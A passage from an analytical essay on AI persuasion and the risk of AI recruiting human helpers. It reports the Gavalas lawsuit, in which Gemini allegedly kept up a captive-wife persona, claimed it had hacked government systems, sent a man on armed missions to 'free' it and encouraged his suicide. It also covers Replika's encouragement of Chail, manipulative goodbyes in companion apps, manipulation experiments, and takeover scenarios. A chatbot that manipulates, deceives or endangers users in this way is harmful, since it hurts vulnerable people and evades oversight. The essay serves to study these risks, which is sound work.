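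*The Wall Street Journal* has independently confirmed some of the story. It reviewed transcripts of the conversations with Gemini and interviewed Joel Gavalas for an article that To Vima republished. Google's public statement doesn't deny that the conversations took place. What Gemini wrote is therefore fairly well established, at least in the passages the *Journal* quotes. There is less evidence for the trip to the airport, because the *Journal* relied on what Jonathan Gavalas told Gemini and cites no witness.

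### From shopping advice to a rescue

When Gavalas started using Gemini in August 2025, he mostly asked about video games, shopping and travel. He was also going through a divorce, and in the transcripts he tells Gemini about problems with his wife and receives sympathetic replies. According to public records cited by the Miami Herald, he was facing a criminal charge and the couple had stopped paying their mortgage. His father says he had no known mental-health problems.

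On 12 August Gavalas began using Gemini Live, which let him talk to the chatbot aloud, and told Gemini it was "way too real". Joel Gavalas alleges that Gemini then adopted a persona his son had never requested. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, the father also alleges that Gemini talked as though it could affect real events, for example by deflecting asteroids from the Earth.

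It is unclear how much of the persona came from Gemini. According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, the complaint alleges that the chatbot began calling itself Xia, but the *Journal* reports that Gavalas chose this name. He also discussed with Gemini whether an AI could be sentient. He may have helped create the character without asking for a romance or a conspiracy.

By September Gemini was calling Gavalas its husband. The complaint, quoted in ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt*, alleges that Gemini convinced him he had been chosen to lead a war to "free" it. He exchanged nearly 5,000 messages with Gemini, about 130 a day, between 25 August and his death, according to Daily Citizen's *Man Takes His Life After Forming Romantic Relationship With AI, Lawsuit Alleges*. His father confirms that he suddenly quit his job in late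 September.

The complaint alleges that Gemini sent him to the storage centre on 29 September to intercept the robot and stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy the evidence and any witnesses. When he reported that there was no truck, Gemini allegedly said the Department of Homeland Security had detected him and told him to abort the mission. On 1 October it allegedly sent him back for a medical mannequin and gave him a door code. The code didn't work, and Gemini told him to withdraw again.

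Gemini then told him that they could be together only if he left his body. The transcripts show that he repeatedly said he was afraid to die and worried about what his death would do to his family. Joel Gavalas alleges that Gemini encouraged Jonathan to continue anyway. The *Journal* also found a couple of points in the final conversation where Gemini told him to seek help and directed him to a suicide hotline.

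### Google's response

Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline "many times". The company says it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, but that "AI models are not perfect". Google thus admits that the product has flaws in general, but does not accept blame for the death. A Google representative also described the conversation as fantasy role-playing.

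The transcripts partly support Google. Gemini reminded Gavalas several times that it was a language model taking part in a fiction, and sometimes tried to end the conversation, but each time the story resumed. Google wrote in its motion to dismiss the case that Gemini tried to stop at one point out of concern for his safety, and Gavalas replied that it had misinterpreted him.

The number of reminders matters less than whether they changed what he believed. Someone who thinks a company is holding a conscious AI captive could believe that the reminder came from the company and the next affectionate message came from the AI itself. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, scornfully compared Google's statement to what a company might say after its chatbot gave someone a bad recipe for kung pao chicken (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old*).

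The complaint also alleges that Google's systems flagged the account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks, but that Google never restricted it. Edelson said it wasn't clear whether the most alarming conversations ever reached a human reviewer.

No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Google had not filed an answer or a motion by April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki. It later asked the court to dismiss the case, and the judge had not decided when Peter Beck reported on the request for Court Watch.

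### What the complaint blames

Joel Gavalas's lawyers argue that Gemini worked as Google intended. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), they write that Google designed it to "never break character" and to increase engagement through emotional dependency. They blame four features.

- **Voice.** Gemini Live responds to emotion that it detects in the user's voice. Google has said that people have longer conversations when they use voice. The *Journal* mentions researchers in Germany and Denmark who suggest that voice may further blur the line between people and chatbots, but this is still only a theory.
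- **Memory.** The day after Gavalas started using Gemini Live, Google introduced a feature that let Gemini draw on past conversations. Without it, he would have had to re-establish the persona in each new conversation.
- **A lasting persona.** The complaint alleges that Google put following instructions and staying in character ahead of safety, so that Gemini kept up the role of a captive wife for weeks.
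- **Dismissing doubts.** When Gavalas asked whether they were role-playing, Gemini allegedly answered that they were not. The transcripts also show that when he asked about safeguards, it assured him that they kept the conversations "safe and respectful".

These features could plausibly reinforce one another, but it's impossible to tell from this case how much each contributed. Gavalas also upgraded to a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, within days of getting voice and memory, so their effects can't be separated by timing. "Never break character" is also too strong, because Gemini did break character several times. The criticism that it kept returning to character fits the transcripts better. Training on user approval can make a model more likely to agree with delusions, but the reports on this case don't reveal how Google trained Gemini.

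### Jaswant Singh Chail and his Replika companion

On Christmas morning in 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and told an officer he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) gives a much firmer account than the untested complaint against Google, because the judge had Chail's journal, his messages to a chatbot and six days of psychiatric evidence.

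Chail had formed his plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar in British-ruled India. He applied for police and military jobs partly to get close to the royal family, and bought the crossbow on 9 November. He didn't join Replika, an app for creating AI companions, until 2 December, so his companion, Sarai, can't have given him the idea.

Sarai did encourage him. When he asked whether he was mad or delusional, it replied that it didn't think so. When he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, it reassured him that he could. On Christmas Eve it agreed that they would be united in death. The prosecution's psychiatrist thought the supportive chatbot may have reinforced Chail's intentions. Another thought Chail's loneliness, depression and suicidal state of mind made him particularly vulnerable to its encouragement.

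But two weeks earlier, Sarai had told him that his purpose was to live. Chail told the police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds and gave himself up because of it. Hilliard accepted this. Sarai seems to have strengthened Chail's resolve and then helped to end the attack, which suggests that it was responding warmly to each message rather than steering him towards a goal.

Sarai broke the illusion and then restored it, as Gemini later did. When Chail suggested that it loved him only because of its programming, it replied, "I'm a robot through and through." The next day it told him that their love was real.

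Hilliard concluded that Chail was psychotic by the day of the attack and was deluded in believing that he was talking to an angel through the app. He also found that Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, to begin in a secure hospital, with a further five years on licence.

Chail chose his own target, bought working equipment and got into the grounds. The only factual detail Sarai is known to have contributed was a claim, recorded in Chail's journal, that the target would be at a castle. By contrast, if the complaint against Google is accurate, Gemini supplied both the aim and the practical details of Gavalas's mission, and most of those details were false.

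### Strong influence and an impossible plan

Gavalas risked prison and his life by cooperating with Gemini, far more than Blake Lemoine risked for LaMDA. Other pressures in his life may have made him more vulnerable, and he contributed to the story himself. Still, it is hard to see why he would have driven to that particular building, twice, without Gemini.

The plan could not have worked. There was no sign of the robot or the truck. Gemini had no access to the agencies it described, though according to the complaint it had claimed to have traced a licence plate and broken into a Homeland Security file server. Even a real robot wouldn't have freed Gemini, because bringing one to a user doesn't move the model's weights from Google's computers into the robot.

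The address was real, and Edelson argues that this helped to convince Gavalas. If he had found no building there, he might have realised that the story was fiction. But a language model can give a real address without any information about what is inside the building, and the accurate address did not make the plan workable.

The failures did not end Gemini's influence. It explained the missing truck as the work of government agents, so the failure seemed to confirm the conspiracy. Explaining a failure this way took less ability than planning a real operation would have, because each new message only had to fit the story so far and what Gavalas had just reported, much as LaMDA's pleas fitted what Lemoine had just written. In Yudkowsky's scenario, by contrast, an AI persuades someone to mix vials of proteins, and if the proteins are wrong, the plan fails whatever the AI says afterwards.

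The case is also weak evidence that Gemini was trying to escape. Memory can carry a story from one conversation to the next, so a persona can last for weeks without the system pursuing a steady aim. Gemini also interrupted the story several times, which would be strange if it were intent on recruiting a helper. After the missions failed, it encouraged the death of the only person known to be trying to get it a body, which makes sense as the next event in a tragic romance but not as a strategy for escape.

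The full logs would show who first mentioned a robot body, and whether Gemini raised the idea of a rescue before Gavalas had expressed any wish for one. The published excerpts suggest that Gemini introduced these ideas, but lawyers for Gavalas's father selected many of the excerpts to support their case.

Gemini's incompetence did much more to protect Google's computers than to protect people. An impossible plan can still get someone killed. If an ordinary delivery truck had pulled in while Gavalas was waiting, its driver could have been in serious danger. The agents that ran shops for Andon Labs could place real orders and hire real workers, so a system could combine that kind of access with the hold Gemini had over Gavalas.

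## Manipulation tests and records of real use: how common is the influence?

The lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas's death can't show how often chatbots influence people this strongly. Researchers have measured some rates of influence in experiments, and AI companies have estimated others from their own records. These rates cover manipulative replies, attempts to argue for crimes, signs of attachment, and conversations that could mislead someone. None measures how often people ran an errand or took a risk for an AI.

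### Google DeepMind's experiment

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a question about public policy, investment or health, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition, how to divide an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two invented food supplements they preferred. They recorded a first view, then either read six one-sided information cards or exchanged at least five messages with Gemini.

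Gemini always had a hidden goal of promoting one option. The researchers gave it only that goal and told it not to deceive anyone for some participants, and told it to use manipulative tactics for others. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side switched to the side that the cards or Gemini promoted.

| Subject | Information cards | Gemini with a goal only | Gemini with orders to manipulate |
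|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, the researchers also used a second language model to search Gemini's replies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency and blaming an outside group. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate people, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. But the instruction to manipulate raised the share of people who switched sides by only about three percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of Gemini's success on policy therefore probably came from ordinary argument.

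Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely where it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt when people were already resisting. In the health conversations, telling Gemini to manipulate people did make a clear difference, but the researchers didn't count tactics there.

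The 8.8% figure is less solid than it looks. The judging model was about 95% accurate on clear examples, but only 57% accurate on a set of harder ones. In a small check, experts and lay readers agreed with each other no more than chance would predict. The figure also counts replies, not conversations. If the tactics occurred at random, a conversation with five replies would contain at least one with probability

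$$1 - (1 - 0.088)^5 \approx 0.37$$

They probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower this figure, while longer conversations would raise it.

In conversations where another language model played the participant, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 22.3% of replies when it had a goal to pursue, but in only 1.9% when it was told simply to help the person decide. With real people, the rate when Gemini had a goal was 8.8%. This gap between simulated and real participants supports Gausen's doubts about tests on simulated users.

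Some participants did more than change their opinions. About 40% of those who had talked with Gemini about policy said they would sign a petition that matched their final view, compared with 34% of those who had read the cards. In the investment task, about 61% of the Gemini group staked part of a small bonus on their chosen funds, compared with 52% of the card group. Gemini had no clear effect on donations or on what people did in the health task. Results also varied by country, so a rate from one is a poor guide to another. Indian participants were more likely than British or American ones to make commitments on policy and health, although their opinions strengthened less.

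### Whether a model will try

*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures only whether models attempt persuasion, because it would be unethical to test on real people whether a model can recruit them for terrorism. Its Attempt to Persuade Eval, developed at the research organisation FAR.AI, instructs a model to persuade a simulated user of one of 600 statements, ranging from "cake is better than pie" to incitements to kidnap people for ransom. A separate model then judges whether each message attempts persuasion.

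In August 2025, many leading models complied with requests even on plainly criminal topics. Claude Opus 4, one of the more cautious models, still tried to comply in about 30% of these cases. After FAR.AI told Google about its results, Gemini 2.5 Pro's willingness to comply fell by more than 50 percentage points in a later version.

The improvement didn't last at Google. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade in about 90% of the criminal cases, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did. Gemini's rate fell to about 25% when the researchers had it reason longer before replying. The rate was still 75% when they shortened the instructions, which had described the exercise as research and urged the model to persuade "as if your life depends on it". These results date from February 2026,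 and the companies have since released newer models.

Statements that undermine human control, such as "You should grant me root access to the system," are especially relevant to whether an AI could recruit help. Even GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for statements of this kind or for conspiracy theories only 15% to 20% of the time. This shows that they will make such a request when instructed to, but it doesn't show that they would do so unprompted. A company may have trained its model to refuse to promote kidnapping without training it to refuse to ask for a password.

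Kowal and colleagues also dispute Google's reading of its own tests. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro attempted manipulation more often than earlier models, but saw no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of somebody switching sides were more than double those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the test had too few participants to confirm a difference. They think the new model probably is more effective. Their criticism is fair, because an inconclusive result isn't reassuring, but the wide margins of error make "probably" hard to defend too. The experiment by Akbulut and colleagues tested only Gemini 3 Pro, so it can't show whether the model is more effective than earlier ones.

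### Companion chatbots and the delayed goodbye

Akbulut and colleagues didn't study companionship or romance, where a chatbot may have an emotional hold on its user. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play a user for four short exchanges, then sent a goodbye message and recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times with each of six apps, and two of the researchers classified the replies by hand.

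Five of the apps produced manipulative replies to 374 of 1,000 goodbyes. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, followed by implying that the chatbot would suffer. Some replies described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed to support users' wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion chatbot doesn't have to manipulate users when they say goodbye.

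These are shares of goodbyes, not of all conversations, and people said goodbye in only about 12% to 23% of conversations in records from Cleverbot, Flourish and an earlier experiment, although they did so more often in long ones. The test also can't show whether the companies planned the tactics. The companies earn money from the time people spend on their apps, but a model imitating a clingy character could produce the same lines even if nobody designed them.

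De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 US adults talk with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who received an ordinary farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those who read "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" stayed for 42 seconds. A message that hinted at something interesting ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") kept people for 98 seconds.

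Participants' own ratings suggested that curiosity and anger kept them talking, but not that guilt did. Many who replied were just being polite, and about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Guilt may work better on someone who has confided in a chatbot for months, but the experiment didn't test this.

A chatbot that pleads with a user not to leave is asking in its own name, so a user who stays because of the plea is cooperating with the AI in a very small way. The company also benefits from the extra time on the app. But the tactic has a drawback for the company, because in a further experiment manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others.

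### What companies find in their own records

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers worked from summaries to protect privacy.

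OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users showed signs of worrying behaviour in a given week. OpenAI based the estimates on definitions of this behaviour that it wrote and mental-health experts reviewed.

| Sign | Counted among | Share | About one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | Claude conversations | 0.076% | 1,300 |
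| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Claude conversations | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Claude conversations | 0.017% | 6,000 |
| Evidence that a user adopted a distorted belief | Claude conversations | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Evidence that a user took an action at odds with their values | Claude conversations | 0.018% | 5,600 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment | ChatGPT's weekly users | 0.15% | 670 |
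| Possible psychosis or mania | ChatGPT's weekly users | 0.07% | 1,400 |

The Claude and ChatGPT figures aren't comparable, because one user may have dozens of conversations in a week. OpenAI's figure for attachment falls to 0.03% when the company counts messages instead of users.

Most of what Sharma and colleagues found doesn't look like a chatbot pursuing a goal. Distorted beliefs usually began with a user's own suspicion, such as a conspiracy against them, which Claude then emphatically confirmed. Distorted actions often involved people who asked what to write to a partner or relative, sent Claude's draft and regretted it. Anthropic concludes that these users "are not being passively manipulated" but hand over their judgement voluntarily. This conclusion is convenient for the company, though it fits the summaries. But people who ask for an opinion can still be misled by the answer, as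 some of GPT-4o's users were when it flattered them.

One summary describes about 50 cases that are closer to an AI gaining helpers. The users adopted false beliefs, including some about "AI consciousness and corporate abuse". Some of the 50 cancelled subscriptions or prepared public announcements. The summary doesn't specify whether the users who did so were the ones with false beliefs about AI consciousness and corporate abuse, or whether Claude had asked for anything.

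The classifiers also leave a lot of room for error. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a "moderate" rating counts as matching a "severe" one. Each rating covers a single conversation, so the classifiers could miss a relationship that develops over weeks. People who regret something they did on Claude's advice may never return to tell it, so the figures for actual harm are probably too low.

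In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to regret an action, but not when they had adopted a false belief. These ratings from real users show the danger of training on approval that Williams and colleagues demonstrated in simulation. However, a model that Anthropic uses to score replies during training neither favoured nor discouraged such behaviour much when Sharma and colleagues tested it.

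Potentially distorting conversations also became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether Claude changed, its users changed, or different people began leaving ratings.

### An illustration: how a small share becomes many people

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. Platformer combined this with the more than 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time:

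$$0.0015 \times 800{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}200{,}000$$

So a share that sounds negligible comes to about 1.2 million people a week. The same calculation gives 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both numbers are illustrations of scale, not counts of people whom a chatbot has manipulated, because the multiplication leaves out a good deal:

- ChatGPT may not have caused the problem. Some people in any large population are lonely or psychotic, and they may turn to a chatbot because of it. The New York Times describes research by OpenAI and MIT, including a month-long study of 981 people, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That could mean that heavy use harms people, that struggling people use ChatGPT more, or both. Voice mode made no difference, which counts somewhat against the idea that voice was crucial in the Gavalas case.
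- Some of the 1.2 million may be false alarms. OpenAI warns that a test for something rare can flag more healthy people than affected ones. If its system wrongly flagged just 0.1% of users, that alone would account for 800,000 people.
- The figure covers one week. Over a year, the total could be much larger if different people show these signs each week, or about the same if they are mostly the same people.
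- Attachment is not willingness to act. To estimate how many people would help a chatbot, one would also need the share whose chatbot asks them for something and the share of those who agree. Nobody has published either.

The last gap matters most here. If chatbots never ask these attached users for help, none will be recruited this way. But suppose, for the sake of argument, that one in 10,000 of them received a request from their chatbot and carried it out. That would be 120 people, a tiny share of 800 million users but enough for a scenario that needs a single recruit.

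### How companies treat the risk

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made opposite decisions about whether persuasion is among the most serious risks of AI. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for identifying dangerous abilities in its models and deciding what safeguards they need. The first version tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and models' ability to act autonomously. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion.

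OpenAI's revised policy concentrates on new risks of severe harm. The company said it would instead deal with persuasion through its written rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, and called AI's persuasive power in politics "still a contested issue".

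The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion wasn't even on OpenAI's new list of risks that need more research before the company can track them. He also rejected the approach of guarding only against dangers that someone can already describe in detail.

OpenAI's decision is easier to defend for political persuasion than for persuasion used to gain access or help. In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of hidden political persuasion had little effect on the voters. But a ban on political campaigning doesn't stop an agent from talking an employee into giving it a password. OpenAI's rules for its models could forbid that, but they don't measure how good a model would be at it. After that decision, in October 2025, OpenAI added a related danger, emotional reliance, to the standard safety tests for future models.

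Google DeepMind added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 and set a "critical capability level" for it, a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, the threshold covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind (2026) still calls this threshold exploratory. The wording doesn't specify how many people a model would have to influence, or by how much, so applying it requires judgement.

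Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, keeps the manipulation threshold and lists it under misuse. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that this version also adds earlier warning levels, which prompt an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. The section on misalignment has levels for stealth, a model's awareness of its own situation and automated AI research, but none for manipulation. The manipulation threshold therefore addresses people who use a model to influence others, not a model that recruits people for itself.

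## What the cases have in common, and whether persuasion needs general intelligence

The nine cases, from ELIZA in 1966 to the contests of 2026, differ greatly in what people did, whose aim that served, which abilities the system needed and how many people the system influenced.

| Case | What people did | Whose aim it served | What the system needed | Who, and how many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | Confided in it | Weizenbaum's and the users' own | Keyword rules | A few early users |
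| LaMDA | Publicised its case and found it a lawyer | One that LaMDA stated when prompted | Replies that fitted a premise | One engineer |
| AI-box games | Typed a release in a game | The human player's | Unknown, since a person played the AI | 6 of 12 gatekeepers, mostly forum members |
| Cicero | Supported its moves in a game | Its designers' | A game planner and short messages | Some of 82 league opponents |
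| Agents that hire | Did paid jobs and small favours | Mostly the testers' and operators' | Money, an account and a clear request | Gig workers, applicants and volunteers |
| 2025 scaling experiments | Changed a survey answer | The researchers' | A coherent, relevant argument | Tens of thousands of paid adults |
| 2026 contests | Changed an answer or gave part of a bonus | The researchers' and a charity's | Many claims, written quickly | Thousands of paid adults |
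| GPT-4o | Spread its texts and campaigned to keep it | The personas' stated aims and the users' own | Warm, agreeable replies | Thousands of campaigners, and an unknown number of persona users |
| Gemini and Gavalas | Went armed to a storage centre | One that the persona stated | A story that absorbed each setback | One man |

The cases in which people gave up the most also involve the fewest people. This is partly because researchers can't ethically test whether a chatbot could get volunteers to risk prison, so accounts of such acts come from court cases and journalism, which rarely cover the users who did nothing. But there may also be a real difference, since facts delivered quickly seem to influence many people slightly, while weeks of attachment seem to influence a few people very strongly.

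LaMDA, GPT-4o's personas and Gemini all produced text that described them as having aims. In each case, the aim could have come from the users' messages or from stories in the training text.

### Four abilities

"Persuasion" can mean changing someone's opinion, keeping them attached, getting them to make a sacrifice, or steering people through a long plan that serves the system's own goals. A system can have one of these abilities without the others, and they seem to require very different levels of capability.

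A fairly weak system can shift opinions. In the 2025 conversations, a Llama model with 8 billion weights did so without training in persuasion, but a Qwen model with 500 million weights had almost no effect. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* concludes from these experiments that the training method matters more than size. That conclusion fits the leading models better than the smallest ones.

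Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, drew on Bayesian persuasion, a theory in which a persuader decides what to reveal to a listener who reasons correctly about it. Suppose a buyer thinks that 30% of used cars are sound, and buys only if a car is at least 50% likely to be sound. A seller recommends every sound car and three in seven of the bad ones. The chance that a recommended car is sound is then

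$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{recommended}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times \frac{3}{7}} = 0.5$$

The buyer takes every recommended car, even if he knows the seller's rule. The seller sells 60% of the cars, twice as many as by recommending only the sound ones. A seller who knows what the buyer believes can find this rule with a short calculation, which doesn't require general intelligence. Cheng and You built training exercises from records of people persuading each other, and report that even small models improved significantly through trial and error. Those gains may not carry over to live conversations, for the reasons Gausen gave about simulated users.

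Keeping a person attached also seems to require little reasoning. A few people confided in ELIZA, though nobody recorded a lasting bond with it. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Jaswant Singh Chail became attached to a companion app in less than a month. He was psychotic by the end, but many of GPT-4o's users became attached without any sign of psychosis. The chatbots in these cases were always available, and usually warm and quick to agree. Jones and Bergen point out that developers now deliberately train models to produce particular psychological reactions in users, so even an ordinary chatbot has had some training in pleasing people.

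It is harder to say how capable a system must be to get people to do demanding things, because their reasons for agreeing vary so much. A simple script can offer money. Cicero's allies expected to gain from helping it, and most of the extra petition signers already supported the cause. The people who took the largest unpaid risks, Blake Lemoine and Jonathan Gavalas, believed that a chatbot was conscious and needed them. LaMDA, a 2022 model, is the weakest system in these cases to have received such help. Even the much stronger models of 2025 and 2026 have not been shown to obtain it reliably. Apparently, a system needs much less capability to get a demanding favour from a rare person than to get one from most people.

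None of the cases shows an AI steering people through a long plan for its own ends. In *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, a scenario on TakeOverBench, a website about AI takeover, an AI combines communication and social engineering with long-range planning. The agents did worst at planning. Those in the AI Village spent days looking for a contact list that one of them had made up, and Gemini sent Gavalas to meet a truck that never came. An AI that recruited a courier, a landlord and an engineer would have to remember what each of them knew, check their work and replace anyone who dropped out. That seems to require much of what people mean by general intelligence.

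Separating these abilities also shows that Bostrom's two thresholds are consistent, since one concerns mastery of social manipulation and the other a single favour.

### Why persuasion might come early

In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that persuasion doesn't require general intelligence. He pointed out that most of the tools already existed in a weak form. Campaigns used software to test messages on different groups, and recommendation systems chose what people read. He also imagined a "coach" that follows a conversation and advises a human persuader. Even if the coach couldn't converse well itself, it might predict how the other person would react and suggest what to say next.

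A program can learn from millions of conversations with similar people, whereas a human persuader has only their own to learn from. Kokotajlo expected this to produce gradual progress, and he expected people's defences to improve too. Even so, he thought modest gains would matter, and that a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would be a big deal for a campaign or a company.

Kokotajlo later called the phrase "AI takeover without AGI or agency" in the essay's subtitle a mistake. He thought he might have had in mind a world in which an ideology becomes entrenched and takes over with the help of AI tools. People would do the planning in that world, so the tools would only need to persuade. This is a good argument that a narrow system could be dangerous when used by people, but it doesn't show that a narrow system could recruit people for itself.

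Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, explains in more detail why persuasion might come before long-range planning. A model learns faster when it gets many results soon after it acts. A conversation ends within minutes, and the developer can then ask the other person what they think. A plan to run a company might take a year to produce one result. Barnes estimated what $100 million would buy if a developer paid people $20 an hour to chat with a model for ten minutes at a time:

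$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{20} \times 6 = 30{,}000{,}000 \text{ conversations}$$

That is more than 500 times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model in 2025. Developers could also start by having the model imitate skilled human persuaders, and use the attitudes people express during a conversation as an early sign of success.

Barnes saw a weakness in this plan. What people report straight after a conversation may not be what they really believe, and data on lasting changes in what they do is harder to collect. The petition experiments have since supported her doubt, because changes in opinion poorly predicted whether people signed. A developer could train on signatures instead, since they also arrive within minutes, but there is much less feedback on whether someone would take a serious risk for a chatbot.

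Her other main argument is about time. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do, but no campaign can give every voter a friend. An AI can spend hours a day with each of millions of users, so it might have a large effect even if it is no more persuasive per hour than a person.

Barnes also guessed that persuading most people depends largely on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and faked empathy or group loyalty, rather than careful argument. The experiments on political opinions are evidence against this, since the most effective models supplied many facts. Her guess may still be right about attachment, since GPT-4o's warmth mattered to many users.

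### Two forecasts and what has happened since

Barnes described two kinds of "moderately competent" persuader. One is a companion made for a particular person, who may use it as much as they like. It qualifies if there is about a 50% chance that the person forms an emotional bond with it within months and that it influences their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. Whoever runs the companion must also be able to choose the opinions it conveys.

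Some people clearly form such bonds, but nobody seems to have given a random sample of people their own companions and followed them for months. OpenAI's estimate of attachment among ChatGPT's users isn't comparable, because many people use ChatGPT only for practical tasks. There is less evidence of the control Barnes had in mind. OpenAI hadn't intended GPT-4o's flattery, and when Velez and colleagues gave a chatbot a hidden opinion to promote, its users' opinions barely changed in eight weeks.

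Barnes's other moderate persuader is an assistant so reliable that people trust it over their friends on questions they can't check. They let it filter their news and become tied to the product. This seems closer to what has happened. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen said that he had found almost every hotel and meal on a summer trip through GPT-5. Altman said that users had consistently named ChatGPT as the product they trusted most from a big technology company. Altman is not a neutral witness, and relying on a chatbot for hotels takes much less trust than letting it choose one's news. But Sharma and colleagues also found Claude users who sent drafts to partners or relatives on its advice and later regretted it.

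The test for "highly competent" persuasion is much harder. A person first hears that the AI has a simulated face, can show fake videos and may be lying, then talks to it for as long as they want. The AI passes if there is about an even chance that the person will trust it more than other sources for the next few days. Nobody appears to have run this test. Costello and colleagues did warn some participants that an AI would try to change their minds, and the warning made no clear difference. However, losing some confidence in one conspiracy theory is a much smaller change than coming to trust an AI more than other sources.

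Barnes estimated a 15% chance that, given about $100 million of dedicated effort, highly competent persuasion would become possible at least a year before long-range strategic planning. She gave each of the moderate versions a 30% chance. She called these numbers "very made-up", but even she thought each version would probably not arrive that far ahead.

A reader of Barnes's essay asked GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, about regulating chatbots five times. Two answers favoured regulation, two opposed it and one was confused. The reader expected chatbots to start pleading for moral status once such pleas were common in public debate, and expected training to strengthen the habit if users rewarded it, even if no company wanted this. The GPT-4o personas that demanded rights in 2025 fit this prediction well, although nobody has established how they arose.

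In the best-known forecast, a post from 25 October 2023 reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, Altman predicted that AI would surpass people at persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". AI has arguably surpassed people in short typed conversations, since it beat elite debaters and professional fundraisers in the 2026 contests. But the winning models were also good at many other things, so the contests can't show that persuasion came well before their other abilities. The contests also didn't test whether an AI could match a preacher or party leader who builds a following over years.

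### Doubts about the power of words

Barnes herself gives an evolutionary reason to doubt that people are easy to manipulate. Our ancestors did better if they could manipulate others and resist manipulation themselves, so people today should have few weaknesses that a stranger can easily exploit. Past attempts fit this expectation. The CIA's MKUltra programme looked for ways to control minds and had little success, though Barnes suspects it was badly run. Political canvassing usually has small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

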